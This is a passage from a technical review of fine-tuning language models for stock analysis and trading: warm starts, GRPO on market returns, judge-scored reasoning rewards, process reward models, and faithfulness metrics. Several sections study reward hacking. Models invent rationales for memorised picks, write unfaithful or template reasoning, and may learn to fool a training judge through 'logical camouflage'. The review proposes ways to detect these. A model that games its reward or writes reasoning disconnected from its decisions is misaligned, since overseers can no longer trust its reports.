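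Pan and Liew noticed that the correct answer was A or B in 76.9% of the questions and D in only 4.2%. A model could exploit this without reading the question, so they trained on all 24 orders of the four options. They also varied the settings of technical indicators, for instance calculating one over 21 days instead of 14. Together, these changes turned 980 training questions into about 27,800 examples.

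They used these examples to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without any reinforcement learning. To test whether this training carried over to trading, they ran 150 simulations of 25 trading days each, split equally between rising, falling and mixed markets. Each day, the model chose how much to bet on a rise or a fall, with no trading costs. Exposure is the average size of its positions relative to its capital.

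| Training | Correct answers | Average return | Exposure | Return in rising markets | Return in falling markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 6.23% | 1.11 | 24.61% | −4.93% |
| Unverified questions, no traces or variations | 71.0% | 1.36% | 1.22 | 27.57% | −14.25% |
| Verified questions with traces | 76.7% | 3.07% | 0.96 | 22.39% | −13.39% |
| Verified questions with variations | 46.2% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
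| Verified questions with traces and variations | 82.4% | 7.64% | 1.70 | 43.66% | −21.67% |

The model learned to answer new questions of the same kind. Without traces, training on the 24 versions of each question led it to choose the same option every time. Its score of 46.2% suggests that this option was correct in almost half of the test questions, whose answers Pan and Liew had not shuffled. A fair baseline is therefore about 46%, rather than the 25% expected from random guessing. But shuffling during training improved the full model's score even though a preference for A and B would have helped on the test. This is good evidence that the full model had learned more than answer positions.

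Transfer to trading was much weaker. The full model's accuracy on the questions was almost 25 percentage points higher than the untrained model's, but its average return was only 1.4 points higher, and its positions were about 50% larger. Per unit of exposure, it earned 4.5%, compared with 5.6% before training. It also lost more in falling markets than any other model in the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general-purpose model from 2025, made money in both rising and falling markets.

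Pan and Liew conclude that high accuracy appears necessary but not sufficient for good trading. However, the untrained model answered fewer questions correctly than two of the trained versions but made more money than both, so their results do not clearly show that high accuracy is necessary.

### Starting without example analyses

In *Towards Smarter Trading*, a master's thesis at the University of Washington, Li (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning could work without a financial warm start. Li applied GRPO directly to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B, which had already been trained to follow general instructions. Each model receives prices, accounts and news, then writes its reasoning, its evidence and a trade that specifies the number of shares and the exit prices.

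Training uses rewards instead of example analyses. For the first 500 steps, the rewards are for format, length, references to the input and following trading rules, such as not spending more cash than is available. For the next 1,000 steps, 60% of the reward weight is on profit over five days compared with doing nothing. The reward for references is easy to get, since just using a word such as "RSI" or "price" adds 0.08.

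On five American stocks from November 2025 to March 2026, Llama's average return rose from 1.22% to 1.96%. This 0.74-point difference has a standard error of about 0.78 points, based on the variation between the five runs the thesis reports for each model. Holding equal amounts of the five stocks returned 3.14%.

The rewards also barely increased the share of Llama's trades that were valid, from 30.6% to 31.4%. The invalid trades were often attempts to buy more shares than the model could afford. When Li removed this arithmetic by training a version that always bought with all its cash or sold its whole position, 73.3% of its decisions were valid. A few worked examples of how to calculate an affordable number of shares might also have helped, but Li did not test this.

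Qwen's reported improvement is much larger, from 70.6% to 98.7% valid decisions, but almost all of it probably comes from a copying error. Two of the five runs listed for the untrained Qwen are identical to two runs of the trained Llama on all five stocks. In the other three runs, the untrained Qwen already made valid decisions 98.0% of the time.

Li's design rules out financial examples as the cause of any improvement, but the measured improvement was too small to be convincing. The experiment also had no warm-start version for comparison, so it cannot show whether examples would have worked better.

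A model can pick up a template even without examples. In one sample, the trained Llama correctly sells a holding in JPMorgan because the price has fallen below its exit level. It first calculates the smaller of "sweet_shares" and "budget_cap_shares", which looks like analysis but contributes nothing to the decision, since a spending limit is irrelevant to a sale. It also describes the same amount as both 2.99% and 10% of the account. A numerical reward cannot teach a model the name of a variable, so these names probably came from the prompt.

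### Choosing examples and detecting imitation

A warm start can be small. Yu and colleagues found that as few as two expert traces made later answers depend more on the reasoning, and that 64 or more had a stronger effect. A developer could begin with a few dozen varied examples and add more until nearly all outputs are valid. The model's ratings should still differ between rollouts at that point, because identical ratings would earn the same outcome reward and give no basis for favoring one rollout over another.

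The model that writes the examples should be accurate as well as fluent. Developers can test candidate models on questions with calculable answers before using their traces. In Trading-R1's procedure, a small model writes much of the trace, so the figures may be wrong even when o3-mini's recommendation is strong.

A developer can run a matched comparison to decide whether the writer of the example analyses should see the answer. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) describes one by Lee and colleagues, in which a model writes traces for the same problems with and without the answer. Both sets go through the same correctness filter and training procedure. In finance, it would make sense to compare the accuracy of the resulting analyses as well as the forecasts.

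Keeping only the traces that predicted the market correctly is a weak filter. Suppose half of the traces are sound, and that sound analysis is right 55% of the time and unsound analysis 50%. Among the traces that were right, the share of sound ones is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.55}{0.5\times0.55+0.5\times0.50}\approx 52\%$$

If the figures were 95% and 5%, as in the earlier arithmetic example, the share would be 95%. Guo and colleagues got more from this filter than we would expect from the 52%, but they had already selected cases in which the evidence matched the outcome. Trading-R1's final stage has the same weakness because it also trains the model on its own outputs that predicted the right direction. A better first filter would check figures against the input and remove future information.

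Finally, developers should hold out some templates as well as some dates. For example, they could write the examples in four formats with different headings, section orders and phrasing, and give each format the same mix of ratings. They would train the model on three formats and test it on the fourth. If its figures are less accurate in the fourth format, or its ratings no longer follow from its evidence, it probably learned the familiar formats more than the analysis.

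For comparison, the developer could train a second model on traces swapped between companies or dates that have the same rating. The swap preserves the style and the decision but breaks the link between the analysis and the input. If this model performs as well as one trained on the original traces, the content of the analyses contributed little. The prompts for both tests should leave out the phrases and formulas used in training, so that the model cannot copy them.

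## Training on returns alone, and adding a check on the reasoning

Example analyses can teach a model to support its claims, but a reward based only on returns does not reinforce this. In the Trade-R1 experiments, Sun and colleagues measured both the returns and the quality of the written reasoning, and their results show how much that quality can fall under such a reward.

The training starts from Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model with eight billion parameters, and uses GRPO with no financial examples. Each prompt contains a day's news, market data and commentary, plus an instruction to follow one of 15 investment styles, such as looking for reliable dividends. The model writes its reasoning and picks up to five stocks. The reward is the excess return of those stocks over the next ten days, minus 0.3 percentage points for trading costs. The training data come from China and run from July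 2024 to June 2025. The tests cover July to October 2025 in China and in the United States, which was not in the training data.

Two rollouts for the same prompt can pick different stocks, so their rewards vary more than with Trading-R1's five ratings. But if they pick the same stocks, they still get the same reward, whatever reasoning they wrote.

### What happened to the reasoning

A second model scored the reasoning from 0 to 1. The table gives averages over five training runs with different random seeds. Two of the rows are for training with a reasoning check in the reward.

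| Model | Return, China | Reasoning score, China | Hallucination rate, China | Return, US | Reasoning score, US | Hallucination rate, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.6% | 0.897 | 0.019 | 16.9% | 0.774 | 0.069 |
| Trained on returns alone | 37.6% | 0.437 | 0.225 | 12.6% | 0.659 | 0.141 |
| Returns plus a reasoning bonus | 39.4% | 0.956 | 0.004 | 11.4% | 0.758 | 0.092 |
| Returns scaled by reasoning | 37.8% | 0.974 | 0.001 | 15.3% | 0.777 | 0.080 |
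| Market index | 17.9% | – | – | 10.4% | – | – |

Training on returns alone raised the Chinese return by 5 points, but the reasoning score fell by half and hallucinations became about twelve times as common. An investor who looked only at returns would have missed both problems.

The extra return is about 3.5 standard errors, too large for variation between seeds to explain. But all five runs traded the same four months, which contain only about eight separate ten-day periods, so the gain could still come from luck in the market. The untrained model had also beaten the index by almost 15 points, so most of the apparent skill did not come from training.

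Sun and colleagues think the model memorised stocks that had done well during training and then invented reasons for picking them. The American results fit this explanation, since a list of successful Chinese stocks is useless there. The return fell below the untrained model's, and the reasoning score dropped much less than in China. Counting how often the model picks the same stocks regardless of the news would test the explanation more directly, but they do not report that count.

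### Scoring three links

Their repair adds a judge, a second language model that scores each rollout's reasoning during training. The input is about 30,000 tokens long, and a judge can easily overlook details in a text of that length. The check therefore has two stages:

1. A program finds the passages that mention the chosen stocks and keeps those closest in meaning to the model's output. This reduces the judge's reading to about 10,000 tokens and halves the evaluation time.
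2. The judge, Doubao-seed-1.8, scores three links from 0 to 1: whether the evidence supports the reasoning, whether the decision follows from the reasoning, and whether the evidence supports the decision. The reasoning score $s$ is the average of the three.

Suppose a model is given news of falling sales but writes in its trace that sales rose and recommends buying. The decision follows from the reasoning, so the link between them might score 0.9. The other two links might score 0.1 and 0.2, for an average of 0.4. A judge that checked only whether the argument was coherent would miss the false claim about sales.

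However, the first stage can keep relevant evidence from reaching the judge. A passage about a competitor's cheaper product may not mention the chosen stock, and a warning the model ignored is less likely to resemble its output. The check is therefore better at catching false claims than omissions. None of the three links tests whether the model's decision depended on the written reasoning.

### Combining the score with the return

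The simplest way to combine the return $r$ with the score $s$ is to multiply them. Sun and colleagues compare this with two formulas of their own. One adds a fixed bonus for reasoning:

$$R = r + 2s$$

The other scales the return:

$$R = \begin{cases} r\,(0.5+s) & \text{if } r > 0\\ r\,(2-s) & \text{if } r \le 0 \end{cases}$$

Take a gain of 4% and a loss of 4%, each with poor reasoning ($s = 0.2$) or good reasoning ($s = 0.9$):

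| Formula | Gain, poor reasoning | Gain, good reasoning | Loss, poor reasoning | Loss, good reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple product | 0.8 | 3.6 | −0.8 | −3.6 |
| Fixed bonus | 4.4 | 5.8 | −3.6 | −2.2 |
| Scaled return | 2.8 | 5.6 | −7.2 | −4.4 |

With the simple product, good reasoning increases the penalty for a loss, because it multiplies a negative number by a factor closer to 1. If all rollouts for a prompt pick losing stocks, training favours the one with the worst reasoning. Both of the other formulas reward good reasoning whether the trade makes or loses money.

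In their experiment, the model trained with the simple product averaged a reasoning score of 0.711 on profitable trades and 0.578 on losing ones. The model trained with the scaled return scored 0.966 on losing trades. Sun and colleagues conclude that the first model learned to reason badly on losing trades to reduce the penalty. This can't be quite right, because the model does not know whether a trade will lose when it writes the analysis. It may have learned to reason less carefully in situations where its picks had often lost. Confusing news could also have caused both the bad reasoning and the bad trades.

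A simpler explanation for the low scores overall is that the simple product barely encourages good reasoning when gains and losses are about equally common. When two rollouts pick the same stocks, it favours the better-argued one after a gain and the worse-argued one after a loss, so the two effects largely cancel out.

The fixed bonus gives reasoning the same weight on every trade, while the scaled return gives it more weight when the return is large. The size of the fixed bonus relative to the return also depends on units. The table counts a 4% return as 4, but if the code counted it as 0.04, the bonus would far outweigh the return. Sun and colleagues do not specify which they used. Units make no difference with the scaled return, because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation.

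As a side effect, the scaled return weights gains more heavily than losses when $s$ is above 0.75. When $s$ is 0.974, the trained model's average in China, gains are multiplied by about 1.47 and losses by 1.03. A stock with an even chance of gaining or losing 10% then gets an average reward of 2.2, compared with 0.4 for one that gains or loses 2%. This encourages the model to pick volatile stocks, although GRPO's rescaling weakens the effect. In China, the model's worst loss from a peak was 12.0%, compared with 9.8% for the untrained model. The other trained models also had larger losses than the untrained one, so the formula is at most part of the cause.

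### Does the check remove luck?

Sun and colleagues argue mathematically that scaling the return reduces noise. They treat the return as the value of the reasoning plus random noise. If a trade makes money by luck and its reasoning score is close to 0, the formula halves the reward, which cuts the variance due to noise to a quarter of its original value.

This leaves out losses, which the formula doubles when the reasoning score is 0. If returns are normally distributed around zero, the overall variance is about 1.8 times that of the plain return for the worst reasoning and 1.6 times for the best. So the formula adds noise in both cases, and slightly more for poor reasoning.

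The argument also holds only if lucky gains come with low reasoning scores. But the judge compares the evidence, the reasoning and the decision without considering the later return, so it can identify badly supported text but can't tell whether a gain came from skill or luck. A careful analysis that earned money only because of a takeover rumour would get a high score and an even larger reward than it would without the check.

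The scaled return can still help in another way, by making the difference between sound and unsound analysis easier to detect. Suppose again that sound analysis picks a winner 55% of the time and unsound analysis 50%, and that every trade gains or loses 4%. With returns alone, the average reward for sound analysis is 0.4 higher, and individual rewards have a standard deviation of about 4. If the judge scores sound analysis 0.9 and unsound analysis 0.2, the average difference rises to 3.3 and the standard deviation to about 5. Relative to the standard deviation, the difference is then more than six times as large.

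About 85% of that difference comes directly from the judge and would exist even if sound analysis had no advantage in the market. Training therefore mostly teaches the model to write reasoning that the judge scores highly, which is useful only if those scores reflect the quality of the analysis.

Within a group of rollouts, a lucky pick can still get a higher reward than a well-reasoned one. A badly argued pick that gains 4% gets a reward of 2.8, while a well-argued one that gains 1% gets 1.4. The judge also has less influence as the model improves, because it scores almost every rollout close to 1, so differences in reward again come mostly from returns.

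### Did the reasoning improve?

Sun and colleagues name only one judge, Doubao-seed-1.8, so it probably graded the model in both training and testing. If so, the Chinese score of 0.974 shows that the model learned to get high marks from the judge it trained with. This could reflect better analysis or a style that this judge rates highly.

In the United States, the repaired model's reasoning score was 0.777, almost the same as the untrained model's 0.774, and its hallucination rate was slightly higher. If training had taught a general skill in using evidence, at least some of the improvement in China should have carried over.

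The American returns are also weak evidence for the repaired model. Sun and colleagues emphasise that it generalised better than the other trained models, but its average return was 1.6 points below the untrained model's. That difference could easily be due to chance, since returns had a standard deviation across seeds of 4.3 points for the repaired model and 4.0 for the untrained one. The repaired model's lead of 2.7 points over training on returns alone is only about 1.4 standard errors.

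The evidence that the check prevented damage is stronger. The repaired model's reasoning score in the US was 0.12 higher than that of the model trained on returns alone, and its hallucination rate was just over half as high. But a good reasoning score in one market did not guarantee a good return in another. The model trained with the fixed bonus had a reasoning score of 0.956 in China and the lowest return of all in the US.

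The ranking of the models is another reason to doubt that the score measures the quality of analysis. In China, the untrained eight-billion-parameter model scored 0.897, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.818 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.543. It would be surprising if these much larger models produced worse analysis. They may have used background knowledge that was not in the retrieved passages, which the judge would count as unsupported.

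One published sample shows that accurate claims can still fail to justify a decision. The prompt, for 13 August 2025, asks for distressed companies with new management and progress in reducing debt, and for only genuine opportunities. In its trace, the model repeatedly writes that the news mentions no new management and no debt reduction. It then recommends five companies anyway, mostly because their results beat forecasts, which "could be a sign of restructuring". It also drops one company partly because sales had fallen by 7%, but keeps another whose sales had fallen by 23%.

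Most of the figures in this trace are correct, and the companies did report the good results it describes. An honest answer would have been that the news contained no suitable company.

### Learning to satisfy the judge

Sun and colleagues stopped training after a fixed number of steps to save computing time. They acknowledge that a longer run might have taught the model to fool the judge. This is a serious concern because the judge's scores, unlike market returns, depend on the text, and a model can learn what raises them.

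The easiest strategy may be to pick a company with an obviously positive headline, repeat the headline accurately and recommend buying. All three links would score well without any false claims, although the price probably already reflects the news. In a more deceptive strategy, which the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls logical camouflage, a model writes steps that have no real connection to its answer but that a reward model rates as sound.

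In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to find the best move in chess. GPT-4o-mini scored the model's analysis for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency, and they used these scores as a reward. Two other models then graded the results on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Training reward | Score from GPT-4o | Score from Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
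| Correct moves only | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| Correct moves and GPT-4o-mini's scores | 2.25 | 2.65 |
| Correct moves and rule-based checks of claims | 3.42 | 3.50 |

Neither independent judge rated the analysis higher when a judge was added to training, and GPT-4o rated it clearly lower. The model often wrote as if it were thinking aloud, and Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o-mini, the judge used in training, scored this style as careful reasoning. GPT-4o-mini is small and fairly old, so a stronger judge might do better. Still, the experiment shows why the judge used in training should not be the only one used in testing.

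*Multi-Dimensional Behavioral Evaluation of Agentic Stock Prediction Systems* (2026) describes a system with three judges from different developers, and treats disagreement between them as a sign of an unclear criterion or a difficult case. Using three judges makes it harder for a model to exploit one judge's preferences, though all three may share some. A developer could also keep one judge out of training. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the held-out judge's scores level off or fall, the model is probably exploiting the training judge's preferences.

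Developers also need to test the judge. They can take a good analysis and change a figure, reverse a conclusion or supply another day's news as evidence. If the judge's score barely falls, that score should not be part of the reward.

### Alpha-R1: a judge that only subtracts

Alpha-R1, by some of the same researchers, uses a judge differently. Its language model reads about the state of the market and selects up to ten factors, which are formulas for ranking stocks by features such as recent price changes. A fixed linear model then uses these factors to choose ten stocks. This makes it harder for the language model to earn the reward by memorising company names, although it could still memorise which factors had worked.

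Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Alpha-R1*, start with the excess return over five days, in percentage points. Claude 3.5 Haiku then gives the reasoning a penalty from 0 to 10 for faults such as contradictions, invented content and repetition. If $P$ is that penalty divided by 10, the reward is

$$R = r - |r|\,P$$

with another 5 points taken off if the output is invalid. The absolute value ensures that bad reasoning lowers the reward after both gains and losses. With $P = 0.1$, a 4% gain earns 3.6 and a 4% loss earns −4.4. With $P = 0.8$, they earn 0.8 and −7.2.

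If we treat $1-P$ as the reasoning score, Alpha-R1 rewards losses exactly as Trade-R1's scaled return does. The rewards for gains differ because Alpha-R1 never scales a gain up. A badly reasoned gain gets almost no reward, and when the reasoning is perfect, gains and losses have equal weight, so there is no extra reward for volatility.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 2024 data and tested it on 2025 data. The trained model's annual return was 47.9% on S&P 500 stocks, compared with 12.9% for the untrained model, and 40.6% on large Chinese stocks, compared with 15.4%. In a run without the judge, the model went from selecting about ten factors to about two, but the researchers did not test that version's returns, so the judge's contribution to returns is unknown. They do not claim that the judge made the model more profitable or that the written reasons reveal how the model chose.

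Other tests show that the model responds to more than keywords. Jiang and colleagues removed words about market conditions from the factor descriptions but kept the explanations of how each factor works. The model retained between 71% and 90% of its performance. When they trained a new model on formulas instead of descriptions, annual returns fell by only 7.4 points in the United States and 4.9 in China. Verbal descriptions therefore seem to help, but a model can earn most of the return without them.

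### Labelling each step

Both of these judges give one overall score to a long analysis, so GRPO still rewards or penalises all of its steps together. A process reward model scores each step separately. *Fin-PRM* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained one on 3,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces for Chinese financial exam questions that come with correct answers and expert explanations. It kept only questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly with reasoning and incorrectly without it, which is a sensible way to find questions where reasoning helps.

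Three scores determine whether a step counts as good:

- For importance, a smaller model continues from the step eight times. The score is the share of attempts that reach the correct answer.
- For quality, a judge model rates the step's logic and relevance from 0 to 1.
- For accuracy, the judge makes two yes-or-no decisions, on whether the step is valid and whether its facts agree with the expert explanation. The score is the average of the two.

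The method then takes a weighted average that gives the most weight to the highest score, and labels a step as good if the result is above 0.5. This can be too generous. Suppose none of the eight attempts reaches the right answer (a score of 0), the quality score is 0.9, and the step passes one of the two accuracy checks (0.5). The weighted average is 0.59, so the step passes, largely because of the judge's high score for how it was argued. With a plain average, the result would be 0.47 and the step would fail.

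Zhu and colleagues also label whole traces, partly because a model could collect rewards for plausible steps without solving the problem. A trace needs 1.25 points to pass. A correct answer earns 1 point, and covering the relevant financial concepts earns up to 1.5, so a trace that mentions all the expected concepts passes even if its answer is wrong.

The scores were still useful despite these weaknesses. When Zhu and colleagues added them to the reward for correct answers, a seven-billion-parameter model reached 70.5% on the exam questions and 62.8% on FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports. They report a gain of 3.3 points over rewarding correct answers alone.

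The scores also helped select 1,000 example traces for supervised training. Training on these traces raised exam accuracy from 45.3% to 58.2%, while training on randomly selected traces lowered it to 43.8%. Traces selected by a large process reward model for mathematics raised it to 57.1%, so most of the benefit came from filtering for sound steps in general, and only a little from financial knowledge. Because all these results measure final answers, they show that scoring steps can help a model answer correctly, but not that its written steps became more accurate.

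This method would be hard to use for stock picking. The importance score requires a correct answer, and if that answer is a market label, a good step could score badly because of an unexpected price move. Expert explanations of past trades would have a similar problem if the experts knew the outcome when they wrote them.

### Checking claims by rule

In some fields, a program can check individual claims without a judge. Kim and colleagues first trained models on example chess analyses with a fixed structure, so that a program could find each claim. Each analysis names several possible moves, says whether each captures a piece or gives check, estimates its chance of winning and predicts the next moves. During reinforcement learning, the program checks these claims against the rules of chess and Stockfish, a strong chess engine. It also checks that the final move is the one the model gave the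 highest chance of winning, and it scores any missing claim as zero.

The reward gives more weight to the kinds of claim the model still gets wrong. For example, the model quickly learned to recognise checks, so their weight fell to a minimum while the weight for predicting later moves rose.

| Qwen3-8B's training | Best move found | Average error in chance of winning | Final move matches own estimates |
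|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 21.2% | 31.0 points | 96.1% |
| Then rewarded for good moves | 53.4% | 45.2 points | 72.1% |
| Then rewarded for good moves and correct claims | 53.6% | 21.8 points | 97.8% |

Checking the claims improved the analysis without making the moves worse. On school mathematics problems, a smaller model got about 76% of the answers right with or without the checks, but its share of correct arithmetic steps rose from 65.8% to 90.5% with them.

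The middle row shows that rewarding only good chess moves made the written analysis worse, even though luck plays almost no role in this setting. So while market noise may have contributed to the collapse in Trade-R1's reasoning score, a less noisy reward would not necessarily have prevented it.

Some of the decline in chess came from models no longer following the expected format. A missing estimate is scored as the maximum error of 100 points, and a four-billion-parameter model trained only on good moves reached that score. Leaving out estimates is still a failure for anyone who wants to check the analysis, but it is different from making more false claims.

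The methods need different kinds of ground truth:

| Method | What checks the reasoning | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-R1 and Alpha-R1 | A judge compares the analysis with the input | A judge that the model cannot easily fool |
| Fin-PRM | A trained model scores each step | Correct answers and expert explanations |
| Rule-based checking | A program tests each claim | A true value or a firm rule for every claim |

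Rule-based checks would work well for many parts of a stock analysis besides its figures and quotations. For the sample about distressed companies, a template could require the model to include the passage that reports new management. The model would have had no such passage for any of its five choices.

The template could also ask for an expected return for each stock the model considers. A program could check that the model picked the stocks with the highest estimates, but not whether the estimates were reasonable, because investors have no equivalent of the chess engine Stockfish to evaluate them. The only later check is the share price, which again depends partly on luck. A judge could assess whether the evidence justifies each estimate, preferably after the program has confirmed the figures, so that fluent writing cannot make up for a false number.

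## Testing whether the written reasoning produces the answer

Even if a program confirms every figure in an analysis and a judge agrees that the figures support a "buy", the model may not have used the analysis to reach that answer. Yu and colleagues directly tested whether the written reasoning led to the answer in models trained by GRPO. They used puzzles rather than financial questions, but a developer could adapt their two measures to a trading model.

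### Cutting the trace short

Causal importance measures how much the answer depends on the trace. Suppose a trace has $T$ tokens and leads to the answer "buy". The tester keeps only the first $k$ tokens, forces the model to answer at once, and records the probability $p_k$ that it says "buy". The score is the average distance between these early probabilities and the probability after the full trace:

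$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two probabilities $p$ and $q$ of the same event, it is

$$\text{JS}(p,q)=H\!\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right)-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(H(p)+H(q)\big),\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

It equals 0 when the probabilities are the same and 1 when one is 0% and the other 100%. As an invented example, take two models that both end up 95% sure of "buy", and cut their traces at only four points:

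| Share of trace kept | Model A says "buy" | Divergence | Model B says "buy" | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 50% | 0.21 | 94% | 0.00 |
| One half | 60% | 0.14 | 95% | 0.00 |
| Three quarters | 80% | 0.04 | 95% | 0.00 |
| All | 95% | 0.00 | 95% | 0.00 |
| Average | | 0.10 | | 0.00 |

Model A reached its answer over the course of its written reasoning, but Model B's answer was fixed at "buy" by the end of the first quarter of its trace. Most of Model B's trace therefore did not contribute to the answer, even if it is accurate.

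On a buy-or-sell question, a model that starts undecided, at 50%, and ends certain can score at most 0.31, because it already gave each answer a substantial probability. On an open-ended question, where the model initially gives the right answer a very low probability, the score can approach 1. Yu and colleagues preferred tasks with many possible answers, so their scores are not a fair standard for a trading model.

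A model could also reach 0.31 by writing pages of balanced commentary, staying at 50% throughout, and picking "buy" at random in its last sentence. Its answer would depend on the trace, but only on that one arbitrary sentence. A high score therefore rules out a decision made before writing, but not a random choice made during it.

### Recovering the answer from the trace

Yu and colleagues' other measure, sufficiency, tests whether a reader could get to the answer from the trace alone. A program deletes the stated answer from the trace. Another model, GPT-4o-mini in most of their experiments, then works out the answer twice, once with the original question and once without it. Writing $q$ for the question, $t'$ for the trace without its answer and $\hat y$ for the other model's conclusion,

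$$\text{SR}=\big[\,\hat y(t')=\hat y(q,t')\,\big]$$

where the bracket is 1 if the two conclusions match and 0 if they differ.

If a trace cites profit that covers interest four times, growing sales and shares that are cheaper than those of similar companies, GPT-4o-mini would probably predict "buy" with or without the prompt, for a score of 1. If the trace contains only a statement that the model has weighed the fundamentals, the news and the risks, GPT-4o-mini can still predict "buy" from the prompt, but the trace alone provides no basis for a prediction, so the score is 0.

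Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is lenient, because a trace can pass with steps missing. It would be even more lenient in finance. Deleting the word "buy" leaves phrases such as "an attractive entry point" that reveal the answer, and two random guesses between buy and sell agree half the time. As printed, the formula also gives 1 if GPT-4o-mini fails to find an answer both times. A developer should delete paraphrases of the decision, use the full range of ratings, and count a missing answer as a failure.

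### What outcome rewards did to 40 puzzles

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks, such as rotating a grid of numbers, sorting words and solving small sudokus. The reward depended only on the answer. Causal importance fell on 19 of the tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, meaning that cutting the written reasoning barely affected the answer.

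They then trained the same model on the same tasks with a prompt to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model trained to reason was on average 5.3 percentage points less accurate than the model trained to answer directly. On the other tasks, it was 18 points more accurate. This is good evidence that the measures are meaningful, because training without written reasoning did not reduce accuracy on the tasks where they indicated that the reasoning had little effect on the answer.

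Another model, Llama 3.2-3B, was the clearest case of learning only the format. By the end of training on futoshiki, a number puzzle, its reasoning consisted of the words "reasoning process here", copied from the template in its prompt.

However, both measures rose reliably on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On hard competition mathematics, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. This is probably because a small model cannot solve such problems without writing out the steps, so rewarding correct answers also reinforces useful steps.

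A trading model can answer "buy" without writing out any steps, and its accuracy can't rise by 50 points if even sound analysis is right only 55% of the time. If the pattern seen in puzzles carries over to trading, the written reasoning will tend to stop affecting the answer when a model is trained on market rewards. It may not carry over, because a long prompt full of financial accounts may need more working out than a small grid puzzle.

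### Two repairs

Yu and colleagues tried to raise both measures on eight of the tasks where they had ended close to zero. For each task, they first trained the model on worked solutions from o3-mini with the final answers removed, so that it would learn how to work through the task. They then applied reinforcement learning as before. The figures below are approximate values at the end of training.

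| Worked solutions | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy rose too, from about 30% without worked solutions to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. The effect could be weaker in finance, because o3-mini could demonstrate a procedure that solves each puzzle, but nobody can demonstrate one that reliably picks the right stock.

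The alternative is to add one of the measures to the reward, which needs no worked solutions:

$$r = r_{\text{answer}} + \alpha\,\text{SR}\qquad\text{or}\qquad r = r_{\text{answer}} + \beta\,\text{CIR}$$

To save computing time, the researchers calculated causal importance at ten points in the trace instead of at every token. With $\alpha$ or $\beta$ set to 1, both measures improved and accuracy stayed about the same. Rewarding either measure also generally improved the other. They worried that the model might raise its sufficiency by repeating the question in its trace, so they rescored the traces with such repetition removed. Sufficiency still rose, which resolved most of the concern.

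For a trading model, this reward would at least separate rollouts that give the same rating. But causal importance would then be a poor test of the finished model, because the model could learn to earn the reward by leaving its decision until the last line, and the coin-flip problem would return. A developer who trains on one of these measures should use a different test afterwards.

### Gains from meaningless rewards

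A model may improve without having learned anything from the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with increasingly useless rewards and testing it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
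| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Chance (half of all responses) | 21.4 points |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 points |

Rewarding answers by coin toss produced almost three-quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. Similar rewards nearly always failed on Llama and OLMo models, whose scores stayed level or fell. Gains were also smaller on AIME 2025, whose problems were newer than the models. Every reward not based on correct answers changed the score there by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

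Part of the explanation is that the model already tended to write its solutions partly as Python code, although it couldn't run the code. Before training, 65% of its solutions included code, and these were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training raised the share with code to over 90%, even with useless rewards. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, that shift would have added only about 8 percentage points to overall accuracy, and under 12 if every solution had used code, so something else must have improved as well.

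In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues argue that such habits grow stronger because of GRPO's clipping. With a clipping range of 0.2, the training objective stops rewarding increases in a token's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value. A token with a 1% probability reaches this limit at 1.2%, but one with a 90% probability never reaches it, because the limit would be 108%. Lucky rewards can therefore strengthen common habits more than rare ones.

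Other researchers disagree about the cause. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) links the effect of random rewards mainly to changes in how widely the model spreads its choices. Gupta and Joshi describe a third explanation, that the test problems were in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1-8B. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause an open question.

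In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains that neither memorised tests nor quirks of the Qwen models can fully explain. They used newly generated school mathematics problems and OLMo-2, a model outside the Qwen family. In one experiment, they replaced the training questions with random tokens, kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, and assigned rewards at random. Accuracy rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Developers should expect smaller gains than the best of 32 runs, but neither the questions nor the rewards contained any mathematics to learn from, so the model must already have had the ability, and training made it easier to use.

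This matters for finance because many of the models used there come from the Qwen family, including those in Fin-R1, FEVO, Trade-R1 and Alpha-R1. If one of them calculates more accurately or writes better theses after training on market labels, the labels may not have caused the improvement.

### The case that correct answers favour correct reasoning

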